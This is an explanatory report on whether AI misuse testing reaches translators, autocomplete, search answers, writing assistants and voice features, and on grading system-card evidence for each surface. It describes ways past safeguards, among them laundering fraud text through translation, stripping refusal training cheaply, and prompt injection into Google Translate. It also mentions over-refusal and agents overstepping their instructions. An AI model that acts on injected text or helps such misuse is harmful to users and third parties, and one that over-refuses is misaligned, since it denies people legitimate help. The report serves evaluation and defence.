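# Whether misuse testing covers AI features beyond chat: translation, autocomplete, search answers, writing assistants and voice

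## Why the place where a model is used matters for misuse testing

Misuse testing checks whether an AI system helps people who want to cause harm. In its familiar form, a tester types a harmful request into a chat and records whether the model declines it. But companies also put the same large language models into translators, keyboards, email, code editors, search pages and voice assistants, and several of these may not involve a request that the model could decline.

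Suppose a fraudster wants to cheat pensioners with a fake message from their bank. If he asks a chatbot to write it, the request makes his purpose clear, and the chatbot can simply refuse. If he instead finds such a message in another language and pastes it into a translator, the input is only the text, with no stated purpose, and the expected output is the same text in English. Refusing to translate it might even do harm, because a pensioner who received the message, her bank and the police may all need to paste in exactly the same words. He could also type the first half of the message into an email and wait for autocomplete to suggest the rest. He has then made no request, and the feature offers only a few words at a time. If it offers none, he can't tell whether a safeguard blocked the suggestion or the software didn't have one.

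A good result for the chatbot is therefore weak evidence about the translator and the email field, even when all three run on the same model. Each is a surface, a product feature through which people reach a model. A misuse evaluation tests whether a model or product helps someone who wants to cause harm. Some evaluations run a fixed list of requests and count the refusals. Others use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system misbehave and change their approach when an attempt fails. Developers publish many of the results in a system card (or model card), which describes a model, its tests and its safeguards.

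Developers have misjudged how people would use a model after its release. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews almost two years of offering GPT-3 through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation and malware, but it also encountered spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Limiting the length of outputs had little effect on rule-breaking, and existing test sets often did not reflect the misuse OpenAI was seeing.

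### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is anything that prevents or limits harmful help from a model. Companies use several because none is reliable alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, lists safeguards for its model Astra that include training the model to refuse, running classifiers outside the model, and later detecting and disrupting abusers.

The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* explains that developers train an existing model further, either on examples of good responses to irresponsible requests or on scores that people or other AI models give to its answers. How well this works varies a lot between models. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to get past its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Refusal training also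 causes over-refusal, where the model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a nurse asks which dose of a drug is lethal.

System instructions, also called the system prompt, come next. The maker of a product writes them in ordinary language and places them before whatever the user types, usually where the user can't see them. They can limit the model to one task or tell it how to handle dangerous subjects.

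Filters are separate programs, often models themselves, that score text or images for signs of harm. An input filter checks what the user sends, and an output filter checks what the model produces. OpenAI uses both for image generation in ChatGPT. A monitor checks the text and images going into the image tool and can block generation, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Companies can also use filters to steer an answer instead of blocking it. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can automatically add instructions to the system prompt.

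Account monitoring works more slowly, looking for patterns across many requests, so it can catch a harmful project whose individual requests look innocuous. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. It can also block one end user without blocking the rest of the organisation, provided the organisation sends a safety identifier (a stable code for each user) with its requests.

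### What travels with the model

Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a company that builds a translator on the model gets that training too. But the model learned to refuse mostly from requests, and only a test can show whether it also refuses when the input is a document to translate. Downloadable models may also lose their safeguards. Clifford, writing about models of the GPT-4 era, noted that anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can often switch off its filters and system prompt by changing a few lines of code, and that one study undid the refusal training of several Llama models for under $200.

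A system prompt applies only to the product it was written for, and the clearest evidence that this matters comes from Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It largely fixed both problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product. A homework app that uses the same models through the API doesn't get that fix unless its maker writes similar instructions. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai safety instructions than through the API without a system prompt, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, again attributes better handling to the claude.ai instructions.

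These comparisons keep the model fixed and change only the instructions, so they isolate the effect of the instructions unusually well. They show that a score from claude.ai doesn't reflect the model alone. But they only compare chat with chat, and most products that use the API have their own instructions, which may be better than Anthropic's or much worse, so the results don't predict how a translator or a keyboard would perform.

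It is harder to tell which filters apply, because the model's developer runs some and the product's maker runs others. Some cover several surfaces, such as the extra checks that, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, operate in ChatGPT, in its coding agent Codex and in the API. But OpenAI also warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that the cybersecurity safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex, and it ties approval for one of its special access programmes to a particular model and product surface. On its first-party products, Anthropic compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Because each of these safeguards applies to particular surfaces, a tester has to find out whether the surface being tested is covered.

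The same safety filter can also have different effects depending on where a model is used. When a filter flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps passed the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered it. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model. Someone counting refusals would have got different numbers in the apps and the API, even with identical flags.

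Small technical choices by a product's maker, such as which interface to use, can also affect which safeguards apply. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an AI agent is acting within its user's instructions. The system covers requests made through OpenAI's Responses API but not those made through another of its interfaces, Chat Completions, where other safety checks still apply. It looks for overstepping agents rather than malicious users, but misuse safeguards could vary in the same way, so two apps that use the same model from the same supplier may have different protection.

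Some filters deliberately apply to only one group of customers. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable, which is available to everyone, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is for organisations Anthropic has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that this arrangement continues in the current versions. A tester therefore needs to know which safeguards apply to a feature as well as which model it runs on.

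The product's developer is responsible for the rest. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers screen content with a moderation tool, red-team their own application, require users to log in, limit the length of inputs and outputs, and give users a way to report problems. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* adds a screening step in which a small model classifies the user's input before the main model receives it. Most of this is advice, and even safety identifiers are optional at OpenAI, while Anthropic lets customers decide whether to pass on user IDs. Without these identifiers, the supplier can see that a customer's product attracts abuse but has much less information for finding the person responsible.

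### What changes from one surface to another

Even with identical safeguards, surfaces would differ in ways that affect a test. The table gives typical cases; individual products depart from them.

| Surface | Who writes the input | How free the output is | What declining looks like | Is the user logged in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Mostly the user | Very free | A sentence of refusal | Usually |
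| Translator | Often someone else, whose text the user pastes in | Tied to the source text | An empty box or an error | Often not |
| Autocomplete | The user, plus the surrounding document or code | A few words or lines | No suggestion | Depends on the app or device |
| Search answer | The user, plus the authors of web pages | Short, tied to sources | Ordinary links and no AI answer | Often not |
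| Writing assistant | The user, plus the authors of incoming messages | A rewrite, draft or summary | An unchanged text or a notice | Usually |
| Voice assistant | The user, plus anyone within earshot | Very free, but spoken | A spoken refusal | Usually, through the device |

Who wrote the input matters most when some of it comes from a stranger. A translator or summariser handles text that the user didn't write and may not have read. This allows prompt injection, in which the system follows instructions in text it should only process. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported a mild case in February, when Google Translate's Advanced mode sometimes followed instructions in the text it should have translated.

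OpenAI advises developers that narrowing the range of inputs and outputs reduces the extent of possible misuse, and that a menu can be safer than an open text field. By that reasoning, autocomplete is poorly suited to producing a long set of dangerous instructions. But it may work well for harassment or fraud, where two lines are enough. In 2022, OpenAI came to suspect that short content that boosts misleading material was a greater risk than long articles. Translation also lets a fraudster target victims in another language, even though it gives him no information beyond what he could read in the original.

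How a feature declines a request affects how testers score it. In a chat, a tester can usually tell a refusal from an answer. Autocomplete may stay blank for reasons other than refusal, so the tester also needs to run harmless text of the same kind for comparison. Otherwise, the count of refusals will include every blank that would have occurred anyway.

People also don't always know that they are using a model. Someone who opens a chatbot does, but someone who reads a suggested reply or a translated label may not, and so has less reason to double-check it. That hardly matters to a fraudster, who judges the output by whether it works, but it matters a good deal to an ordinary user who acts on a wrong answer.

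How much account monitoring can do depends on whether users log in. OpenAI holds Astra to stricter behaviour for accounts it assesses as higher risk, which requires an account with a history. For products that people can try without logging in, OpenAI suggests that developers send a session ID, but someone who starts a new session may then look like a new person.

The features that use a model can also change after testing. In late February, Sheets (2026), a product manager at Google, announced an "ask" button in Google Translate that lets users ask follow-up questions about a translation. A test of Translate in January would have missed this feature, which is close to a chatbot and was in the app by March.

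The case for testing voice separately rests on how systems process speech. In other respects, voice seems to need a separate test least, since it is a conversation in which the model can say anything and can easily decline. A filter that reads text needs a transcript, and if the transcript is wrong, the filter checks the wrong words. A spoken reply often starts before the model has finished composing it, so an output filter must either check fragments or delay the conversation. The available safeguards also differ. Microsoft applies default safety policies, including content filters, to all the OpenAI models in its Azure service except the Whisper models. That exclusion is probably harmless by itself, because Whisper only turns speech into text, but a company that feeds the transcript to another model can't assume that a filter has already checked it. OpenAI's safety identifiers also do not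 carry over to its Realtime voice sessions. The developer has to send them again for each session, and if the developer forgets, a user whom OpenAI has blocked in text chat may be able to continue by voice.

### Three kinds of harm that tests mix up

In misuse, the user intends harm. A well-meaning user can also come to harm, for instance when someone in a mental health crisis gets a careless answer. And a third party can attack the user by planting instructions in a web page or an email that the user's assistant will read. Anthropic's September system card covers these in separate sections on harmful requests, on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and on prompt injection. It breaks down the prompt injection results by coding, computer use and browser use.

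Outside tests often mix the three, partly because one tester plays every role. Someone who types an instruction into a translation box and gets a chatty reply both wrote the text and is the user. The reply proves that the translator can follow instructions in text it should translate, a weakness that a third party might exploit. To prove misuse, the tester would also have to obtain something harmful, preferably something the company's chatbot refuses to give. Questions about self-harm raise a similar problem, since a flat refusal may be the right response to someone who wants to hurt another person but a poor one to someone in despair.

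The remedies also differ. Requiring a log-in and blocking repeat offenders are sensible measures against misuse. They do much less against a third party who plants instructions in an email, because the requests then come from the victim's account, which the monitoring system would flag.

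## Listing every product feature that runs the model

To check whether misuse testing covers every product feature that runs a model, a tester first needs a list of those features, and probably won't find one ready-made. Companies describe their models and products in separate documents, so the tester has to match them up.

The list needs one line per feature, because a single product can contain several. Google Translate gained Gemini's translation abilities in December 2025, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in December* (2025). Google added a button for follow-up questions in February and a separate model for live speech in June. Testing only the text box would miss both the button and live speech.

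### Where to look

1. Start with the model card. Google's cards have a part headed "Distribution", which lists the channels through which people can reach the model. Save a dated copy, because companies revise their cards.
2. Read the company's announcements and the press coverage of the launch. These often name consumer features that the card omits. They also name features that don't exist yet, so note whether each one is live, in preview or only planned.
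3. Go through the help pages and settings of each product, which should show who gets the feature and whether they can turn it off.
4. Read the developer documentation for the exact name of the model, the kinds of input it accepts and the tools it can use. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, for example, shows that this speech translator can't search the web, run code or call other software.
5. Look for businesses that have built on the model. Launch posts and collections of case studies are the easiest places to find them.

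Each line should also carry its source and date, since the model behind a feature may change within weeks.

An AI agent can do some of the searching. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used one alongside the researchers' own search to score companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. For the six companies where they tried it, the agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, and missed information they had found on 8. It did best on the distribution and use of models, which is the kind of information this list requires. But it also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers still reviewed everything it found.

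### A worked example with Google's Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) lists seven channels for the model. Four are products that people use directly: the Gemini app, the Gemini Enterprise app for workplaces, the coding tool Antigravity, and AI Mode in Google Search. The other three (Google AI Studio, the Gemini API and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform) serve developers, who could use any of them to build many more products.

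The list had changed by August, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gave six channels and did not include AI Mode. AI Mode may still have run on 3.5 Flash, or it may have moved to another model, such as the 3.6 Flash listed for July in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated index of the cards. The index is organised by model, so readers can't look up AI Mode to find which model it currently uses. The safest entry for AI Mode is therefore "Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to the card of May 2026".

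Comparing a model card with launch coverage can reveal features that the card omits. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (June 2026) lists Google Translate, AI Studio and the Gemini API. The Tech Outlook's *Google releases Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* also reports a private preview for businesses in Google Meet. Google may have left Meet off the card because few customers had access, but a tester who relied only on the card would have missed live translation in video meetings.

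Sources differ on which products use Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which turns speech into text and launched in August. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* lists the Gboard keyboard, Antigravity, AI Studio and the Gemini app on macOS, with the Chrome browser to follow. Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026) attributes a longer list to Google that also includes Gmail, Docs, Keep, Search Live and Gemini Live, none of which appear in Google's post.

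The next step is to check each product against the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026). The card lists channels separately for each of its three models, so a product such as Gmail could appear under Transcribe, which handles recordings, or Transcribe Live, which handles speech as it arrives. If a product is on neither list, the news report remains its only source, and the tester should look for confirmation in the product itself. Dictating a sentence into Gmail and seeing whether the "ums" disappear would be weak confirmation, because other models can also remove them.

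Google's post also shows why listing only the model's name isn't enough. In Gboard, Transcribe powers Rambler, which tidies up dictated text and can change its style on request. In the Gemini app on macOS, the same model can pass work to other Gemini models, so a spoken command can summarise a file on the computer or generate an image. Someone who listed both features as "speech to text" would probably give them the same short test, although the macOS version can do far more for someone trying to misuse it.

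### The same search at other companies

OpenAI's voice models show how features that are only planned complicate the list. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced three models in May, for conversation, translation and transcription, and gave examples from several businesses. Deutsche Telekom was testing the translation model for customer support, Zillow was building an assistant for finding homes, Priceline was working towards letting travellers manage trips by voice, and Vimeo demonstrated a video being translated as it played. These are good leads, but the post doesn't establish that the public could use any of the four at the time.

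The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is a useful source on OpenAI's own products. It is one of the company reports behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In it, OpenAI states that its model o3 powered the research tool Deep Research and was available in several paid versions of ChatGPT. This information dates from 2025, so it is a starting point for a search today.

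The Index also gives a rough idea of how much other companies disclose. In the 2025 edition, nine of the 13 companies scored a point for disclosing their model's top five distribution channels. The Index defines a channel as a way to query the model or download its weights, so a company can score without naming the features that use the model. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google got the point for three channels: the Gemini app, AI Studio and Vertex AI, its platform for business developers. It got no point on a separate question about which of its own products used the model. OpenAI got a point for its products but none for its channels. Google also scored on outside companies' products by stating that it had no figures on them.

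The Index's seven "impact" questions are more informative for this purpose. They cover the products built on a model and who uses them, and companies scored 29% on average. Amazon got none of the seven points, Meta and OpenAI got one each, and Anthropic and Google got two each. Anthropic did better on usage data, scoring three out of five, and Wan and colleagues credit it with publishing findings from a million conversations. Such findings help a tester understand what people do with Claude, but they are much less useful for finding the products that contain it. Microsoft and Apple declined to take part.

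The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of that fall may be due to changes in the Index, which had 55 new questions and covered a different set of companies.

The best place to begin therefore depends on the company:

- **Anthropic:** its own apps, then businesses that use its API.
- **Microsoft:** its product pages, read together with OpenAI's system cards where a feature runs on an OpenAI model.
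- **Apple:** the features in a device's settings, working back to the model.
- **Meta:** its own apps, then products that others have built on Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download.
- **Amazon:** its own products, then customers of Bedrock, the platform through which it offers models to developers.

### A catalogue of surfaces

The catalogue below applies the procedure to the Google and OpenAI examples. Dates show when the source named the model, and the feature may have switched to a different model since then. "Not stated" in the last column means the model cards and the Transcribe launch coverage don't mention an off switch, so the tester has to check the settings.

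| Surface | Example product | Model behind it, if disclosed | Who supplies the input | How free the output is | Can users switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Gemini app | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | Mostly the user | Very free | Users open it by choice |
| Search answer | AI Mode in Google Search | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | The user and the authors of web pages | An answer tied to sources | Not stated |
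| Written translation | Google Translate | Gemini (December 2025) | Often someone other than the user | Tied to the text, apart from follow-up questions | Not stated |
| Speech translation | Google Translate | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate (June 2026) | Anyone within earshot | Tied to the speech | Not stated |
| Keyboard dictation | Rambler in Gboard | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe (August 2026) | The speaker | Tidied or restyled speech | Not stated |
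| Keyboard autocomplete | Typed suggestions in Gboard | Not named in the 3.5 or 3.7 Flash cards | The user | A few words | Not stated |
| Dictation in email and documents | Gmail, Docs and Keep | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, according to Android Authority (August 2026) | The speaker | Tidied speech | Not stated |
| Voice commands on a computer | Gemini app on macOS | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and other Gemini models (August 2026) | The speaker, plus files and the screen | Very free | Not stated |
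| Coding tool | Antigravity | Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 3.5 Transcribe for dictation (August 2026) | The user, plus open files | Code and text | Dictation uses the screen only with permission |
| Research assistant | OpenAI's Deep Research | o3 (2025) | The user and the authors of web pages | A long report | Users start it by choice |
| Customer-service translation | Deutsche Telekom, in testing | GPT-Realtime-Translate (May 2026) | The customer and the company's staff | Tied to the speech | Up to the business |

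The list is more useful if it records whether users can turn each feature off. If they can't, more people will encounter the feature without having chosen to. An off switch also lets testers run the same input with the feature on and off, which helps separate the model's contribution from that of the rest of the software.

### Why the list stays incomplete

Companies change the model behind a feature without renaming the feature. Transcribe replaced an older speech model called Chirp 3, and Google said at the launch that people were already using the new model in Rambler and on macOS, before it had been announced by name. Replacements also come quickly. Google DeepMind dates the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 19 May and the card for 3.8 Flash to 2 September, with two more Flash models in between.

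Outside products can change in the same way, even when their makers do nothing. OpenAI told the Index that developers can request a model by a general name, such as "o3", or by a name with a date. An app that uses the general name gets each new version automatically, while a dated version stays fixed until OpenAI withdraws it, with at least three months' notice. OpenAI announces new versions in its release notes, but the app's users have little reason to read them. A tester who can talk to the app's maker should ask which kind of name the app uses.

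Some features may run on small models that the company never names. Autocomplete has to produce suggestions almost instantly, which is a good reason to use a small model. Even a named model can come in several versions, because a company can make it cheaper to run by storing the model's numbers less precisely (quantisation). Neither Google nor OpenAI disclosed to the Index how precisely it stored the models it served. Two features that both run "on Gemini" may therefore behave differently, and test results for one might not apply to the other.

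Products from outside developers are the largest gap, and the model's developer may not be able to fill it. Google told the Index that it had no figures on which outside products used its model most, though it pointed to a collection of more than 600 case studies. IBM and the business-software company Writer said they lacked information from their customers about how much people used their models and for what. Another company may also sit between the model's developer and the product's maker. Google names seven platforms, including LiveKit and Vercel, that help developers build voice products on Gemini, so the maker of a talking toy might deal mainly with one of them.

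OpenAI requires developers to tell people when they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious. This disclosure helps a tester spot an AI feature but doesn't identify the model. For outside products, the practical approach is to sample, starting with those that have many users or would be most useful for fraud or harassment, and to ask each maker which model it uses. If a maker won't answer, the feature should stay on the list with its model marked unknown, because the tester can still try harmful requests on it.

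## Reading system cards for what was tested, and where

For each feature on the list, a tester also needs to know whether anyone has tested it for misuse. The obvious place to start is the system card of the model behind the feature. But developers write these cards about models, so a card can contain dozens of safety results without connecting any of them to a search page or a keyboard. Readers can easily mistake "Google tested Gemini 3.5 Flash" for "Google tested AI Mode", especially when the card lists AI Mode among the places where people can use the model.

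### Four grades of evidence

One way to avoid that mistake is to give every surface one of four grades.

| Grade | What the developer has published about the surface | Wording that earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | A figure or specific finding from tests on that surface | The surface's name beside a score or a described failure |
| Stated test | A statement that the developer tested it, without results | "We red-teamed" followed by the name of the feature |
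| Inherited assessment | A conclusion that rests on tests of a related model | "Based on the results for" another model |
| No statement | Nothing about whether tests covered it | The surface appears only in a list of channels, or nowhere |

The table is ordered from the most direct evidence to the least direct, not from good news to bad. A published result can be terrible, and a carefully argued inherited assessment may be more useful than a bare claim that testing took place.

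A feature earns the grade of "stated test" only if the developer names the feature it tested. Otherwise, a general sentence about testing "our products" would earn the grade for everything the company has released. A list of distribution channels isn't enough either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) presents the company's fuller information on distribution and intended uses as help for developers building on the model. Its list of channels shows where people can get the model, but Google may or may not have tested it in each of those places.

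Each kind of harm needs its own grade, because a developer may have tested a feature thoroughly for child safety and not at all for fraud. The tester should also note whether the test ran on the bare model, the model behind an API, or the finished product with its own system instructions and filters. Anthropic made this easy in July by comparing Claude Opus 5 with and without the claude.ai safety instructions. But those instructions are only one layer of claude.ai, so unless the filters were also running, the accurate entry is "model with claude.ai instructions" rather than "claude.ai".

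### Gemini 3.5 Flash, line by line

The card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, is seven pages long. Google built the model on Gemini 3 Flash, and the card refers readers to the older model's card, from December 2025, for much of the detail, including the training data, known limitations, safety policies and approach to safety evaluation. So the newer card doesn't specify whether the automated safety tests ran with any system instructions or filters, and a reader who wants to know has to check the older one.

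The next lines list what the model accepts (text, images, audio and video) and what it produces (text). The safety scores further down cover text, several languages and images, but not audio or video. Google DeepMind describes the table as "some of" its internal evaluations, so it may have tested both. But for a feature that takes in speech or video, the card gives no automated safety result for those inputs, even for the model as a whole.

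The section on content safety comes after the seven channels. Each score in it compares the model with its predecessor. The table below shows the May scores beside those in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for a September model that also runs in AI Mode.

| Automated test | 3.5 Flash against 3 Flash (May) | 3.8 Flash against 3.7 Flash (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | -3.9 | -0.4 |
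| Multilingual safety | -2.6 | +5.4 |
| Image-to-text safety | 0 | 0 |
| Tone | +8.9 | +0.2 |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.8 | +1.1 |

All the figures are differences in percentage points. In the September card, a lower number is better on every row except tone. The May card marks improvements by colour but gives two different colour keys, so a reader with a plain-text copy has to work out the direction from the summary, which reports that 3.5 Flash did better on both safety and tone.

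### What a relative score can show

The card doesn't define the text safety score exactly, but it seems to be the share of test answers that broke Google's policies. If so, 3.5 Flash's rate was 3.9 percentage points lower than 3 Flash's. That could be a drop from 5% to 1.1%, which would be a big improvement, or from 40% to 36.1%, which would leave the newer model still failing often. Since a rate can't fall below zero, we can only be sure that the older model's rate was at least 3.9%. These rates also apply only to Google's test prompts, which may be much harder than what people ordinarily type.

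The card also omits the number of prompts, so a reader can't judge how much of a change is chance. Suppose each model answered its own set of 1,000 prompts and had a true failure rate of 10%. Chance alone would then produce a gap of at least 2.6 points, the size of the multilingual improvement, in about one comparison in 20. Using the same prompts for both models would reduce the noise, and Google may well have done so. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the scores vary, and its staff review flagged answers for anything dangerous.

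The bigger problem for checking individual surfaces is that one score can hide opposite changes. In an invented test, 90% of the prompts are chat requests and 10% are documents to translate. The older model fails on 10% of each, while the newer model fails on 5% of the chat requests but 16% of the documents. The newer model's overall failure rate is 6.1%, an improvement of exactly 3.9 points, although it has become much worse at handling translation requests. Nothing in the card suggests this happened, but a reader couldn't detect it from the score or tell from the card whether the test included any documents to translate.

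Readers also can't add up the changes from one card to the next to measure the models' total progress, because Google keeps improving its tests and warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

Relative scores still help someone who has tested a feature on the older model decide what to retest. The 5.4-point rise in September is a good reason to repeat any tests in languages other than English. Google DeepMind calls this a slight decline and adds that manual review found the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". That may be right, but the same sentence appears in the May card, when the multilingual score had improved. It is probably standard text, so it is weak evidence about this decline. The September card doesn't name the languages, so the tester has to choose them.

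### The rest of the card

Google also had people attack the model by hand. These red teamers worked outside the team that developed it, which makes their findings more credible. According to the May card, 3.5 Flash met the launch thresholds for child safety and matched or beat 3 Flash on content safety overall. The red teamers also looked for problems outside Google's strict policies and found "no egregious concerns". This is a reasonable summary of a model test, but it contains no figures and omits where the testers accessed the model, so they could have used the Gemini app, AI Mode or an internal tool.

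The last part of the card covers capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add protections. Google calls them Critical Capability Levels. Google says it relied on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model that reached none of the levels. It judged that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new abilities in these areas and was therefore also unlikely to reach any. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity, Google ran additional tests on 3.5 Flash in that area and found it below the critical level.

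For dangerous capabilities, the tester should write "inherited assessment" beside AI Mode, because the conclusion is carried over from 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash and then to AI Mode, with one step fewer for cybersecurity. This makes some sense, because a model that can't plan a biological attack doesn't gain that ability by being put on a search page, although access to live search results could add some capability.

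AI Mode's grade for content safety is "no statement" because the card contains no conclusion about how the model behaves there. Refusals depend on system instructions and the form of the input, so the model's scores aren't enough to grade AI Mode, though Google could argue that they should count because AI Mode runs the model it tested. Applying the scores to every surface on the channel list would also give them all the same grade, so the grades couldn't be used to compare them.

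The written record should cover only what the tester searched. For this one document, it could read: "AI Mode, content safety: no published result was found in the Gemini 3.5 Flash card of May 2026, checked on 5 December 2026." Before dropping the words "in the Gemini 3.5 Flash card", the tester would also have to check the two older cards that this card refers to, Google's page on evaluation methods, and whatever Google has published about AI Mode itself. Speech features need a further search because Google DeepMind publishes separate cards for its audio models.

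The record also needs updating when the model changes. AI Mode was missing from the channels listed for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August but is back on the list for September's 3.8 Flash, so the tester's entry can now name that model. The grades stay the same but are inherited differently, because Google DeepMind bases its conclusion about dangerous capabilities in 3.8 Flash on tests of 3.7 Flash, whose card didn't list AI Mode as a channel.

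### The newest general-purpose models

Developers tend to publish longer documents for more capable models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long. Its chapters on misuse cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. A separate chapter on safeguards has sections on "coverage evaluations" and on how well the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them.

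A tester interested in surfaces should begin with the misuse chapter, but its headings alone don't justify a grade. "Coverage" could mean the range of dangerous topics the safeguards catch or the range of products they protect. The first meaning is more likely, because the headings beneath it are cybersecurity and weapons. No heading in the chapter names a product, so any result for the Gemini app or AI Mode would be in the text or tables. The tester should look there for the product's name and check whether the safeguards described earlier in the report were switched on.

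OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests "drawn from production" and from human red teaming. It also reports that the model is safer in agentic settings, where it carries out tasks, when asked to help with harmful acts such as planning a violent attack or committing fraud. "Production" means real use, so the production requests are probably more realistic than invented ones. But the phrase only describes where the requests came from, and OpenAI could have replayed them on the bare model. They might also come mostly from ChatGPT, in which case they would reveal little about a writing assistant.

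Other OpenAI figures cover only one layer of safeguards. OpenAI attributes Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on its cybersecurity tests to investment in the "model layer", which it presents separately from the classifiers that run outside the model. A product that uses Astra could stop more requests than this figure suggests, because the product's filters may catch some of the remaining 8.5%. It could also stop fewer if it presents requests in a form that the tests didn't include.

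On 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The sentence is about alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended, but the same logic applies to misuse. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and its surfaces need grades based on its own card rather than the September grades.

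Anthropic gives Fable stronger protections than Mythos in biology and cybersecurity, so the first thing to check in a result for Anthropic's models is which of the two was tested. A biology result from Mythos can't be counted as a result for a product that runs Fable, and would probably make that product look less safe than it is. The distinction should matter much less for fraud or harassment, which the extra protections don't cover.

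The Fable 5.2 card also separates answering from acting. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section commentary on the card, lists one chapter on safeguards and harmlessness and another on agentic safety, which includes malicious influence campaigns and prompt injection. This division is helpful for a coding tool or a browser assistant, which let the model act, but much less so for a translator, which fits neither chapter well. A result for "agentic" use applies to a particular product only if Anthropic ran the test with that product's instructions and tools.

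Assessments carried over from an earlier model can be harder to spot than Google's. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. The comparison supports part of the conclusion, as it does at Google, but Anthropic also examined Opus 5 directly. The tester has to read further to see which tests support which conclusions.

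xAI has come closest to organising a card by surface. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) distinguishes the consumer apps, which it calls Grok 4 Web, from the API for businesses, and introduces its evaluations as covering both. If the results appear separately for each, both surfaces earn "published result". If one figure covers the two together, the card supports only "stated test" for each.

A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) used different wording. It states that all the evaluations ran on a "near-final release checkpoint", a saved copy of the model from shortly before release. This describes a test of the model itself, in a version that may differ slightly from what users received. Both cards are more than a year old, so they are useful examples of wording but poor evidence about the Grok products people use today.

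Whoever downloads Meta's Llama 4 chooses the instructions and filters that surround it. A test result from Meta's own assistant therefore would not apply to another company's keyboard, even if both ran the same model. The keyboard would stay at "no statement" until that company published its own test.

A milder version of this problem affects models that companies sell only through the cloud. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers for harmful content and for attempts to get past safeguards. It is a paid option that adds delay, so some customers will use it and others won't. Products within a single channel on a model card, such as a developer platform, can therefore have quite different protection, and one test result from that channel wouldn't cover them all.

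### Tests that companies may not publish

A surface graded "no statement" may still have been tested extensively. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) on responsible AI describes red teaming of "our models and products". Before launch, a forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, while applications go through separate expert risk reviews. One of Google's red teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 across text, audio, images, video and AI agents.

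This makes it quite likely that Google has tested some of its products for misuse without publishing the results, because it would be odd to run a separate review for applications and never try to misuse one. But the report doesn't divide the 350 exercises by product. They could have covered 50 features or concentrated on the Gemini app, so the number alone isn't enough to raise the grade of AI Mode or Google Translate.

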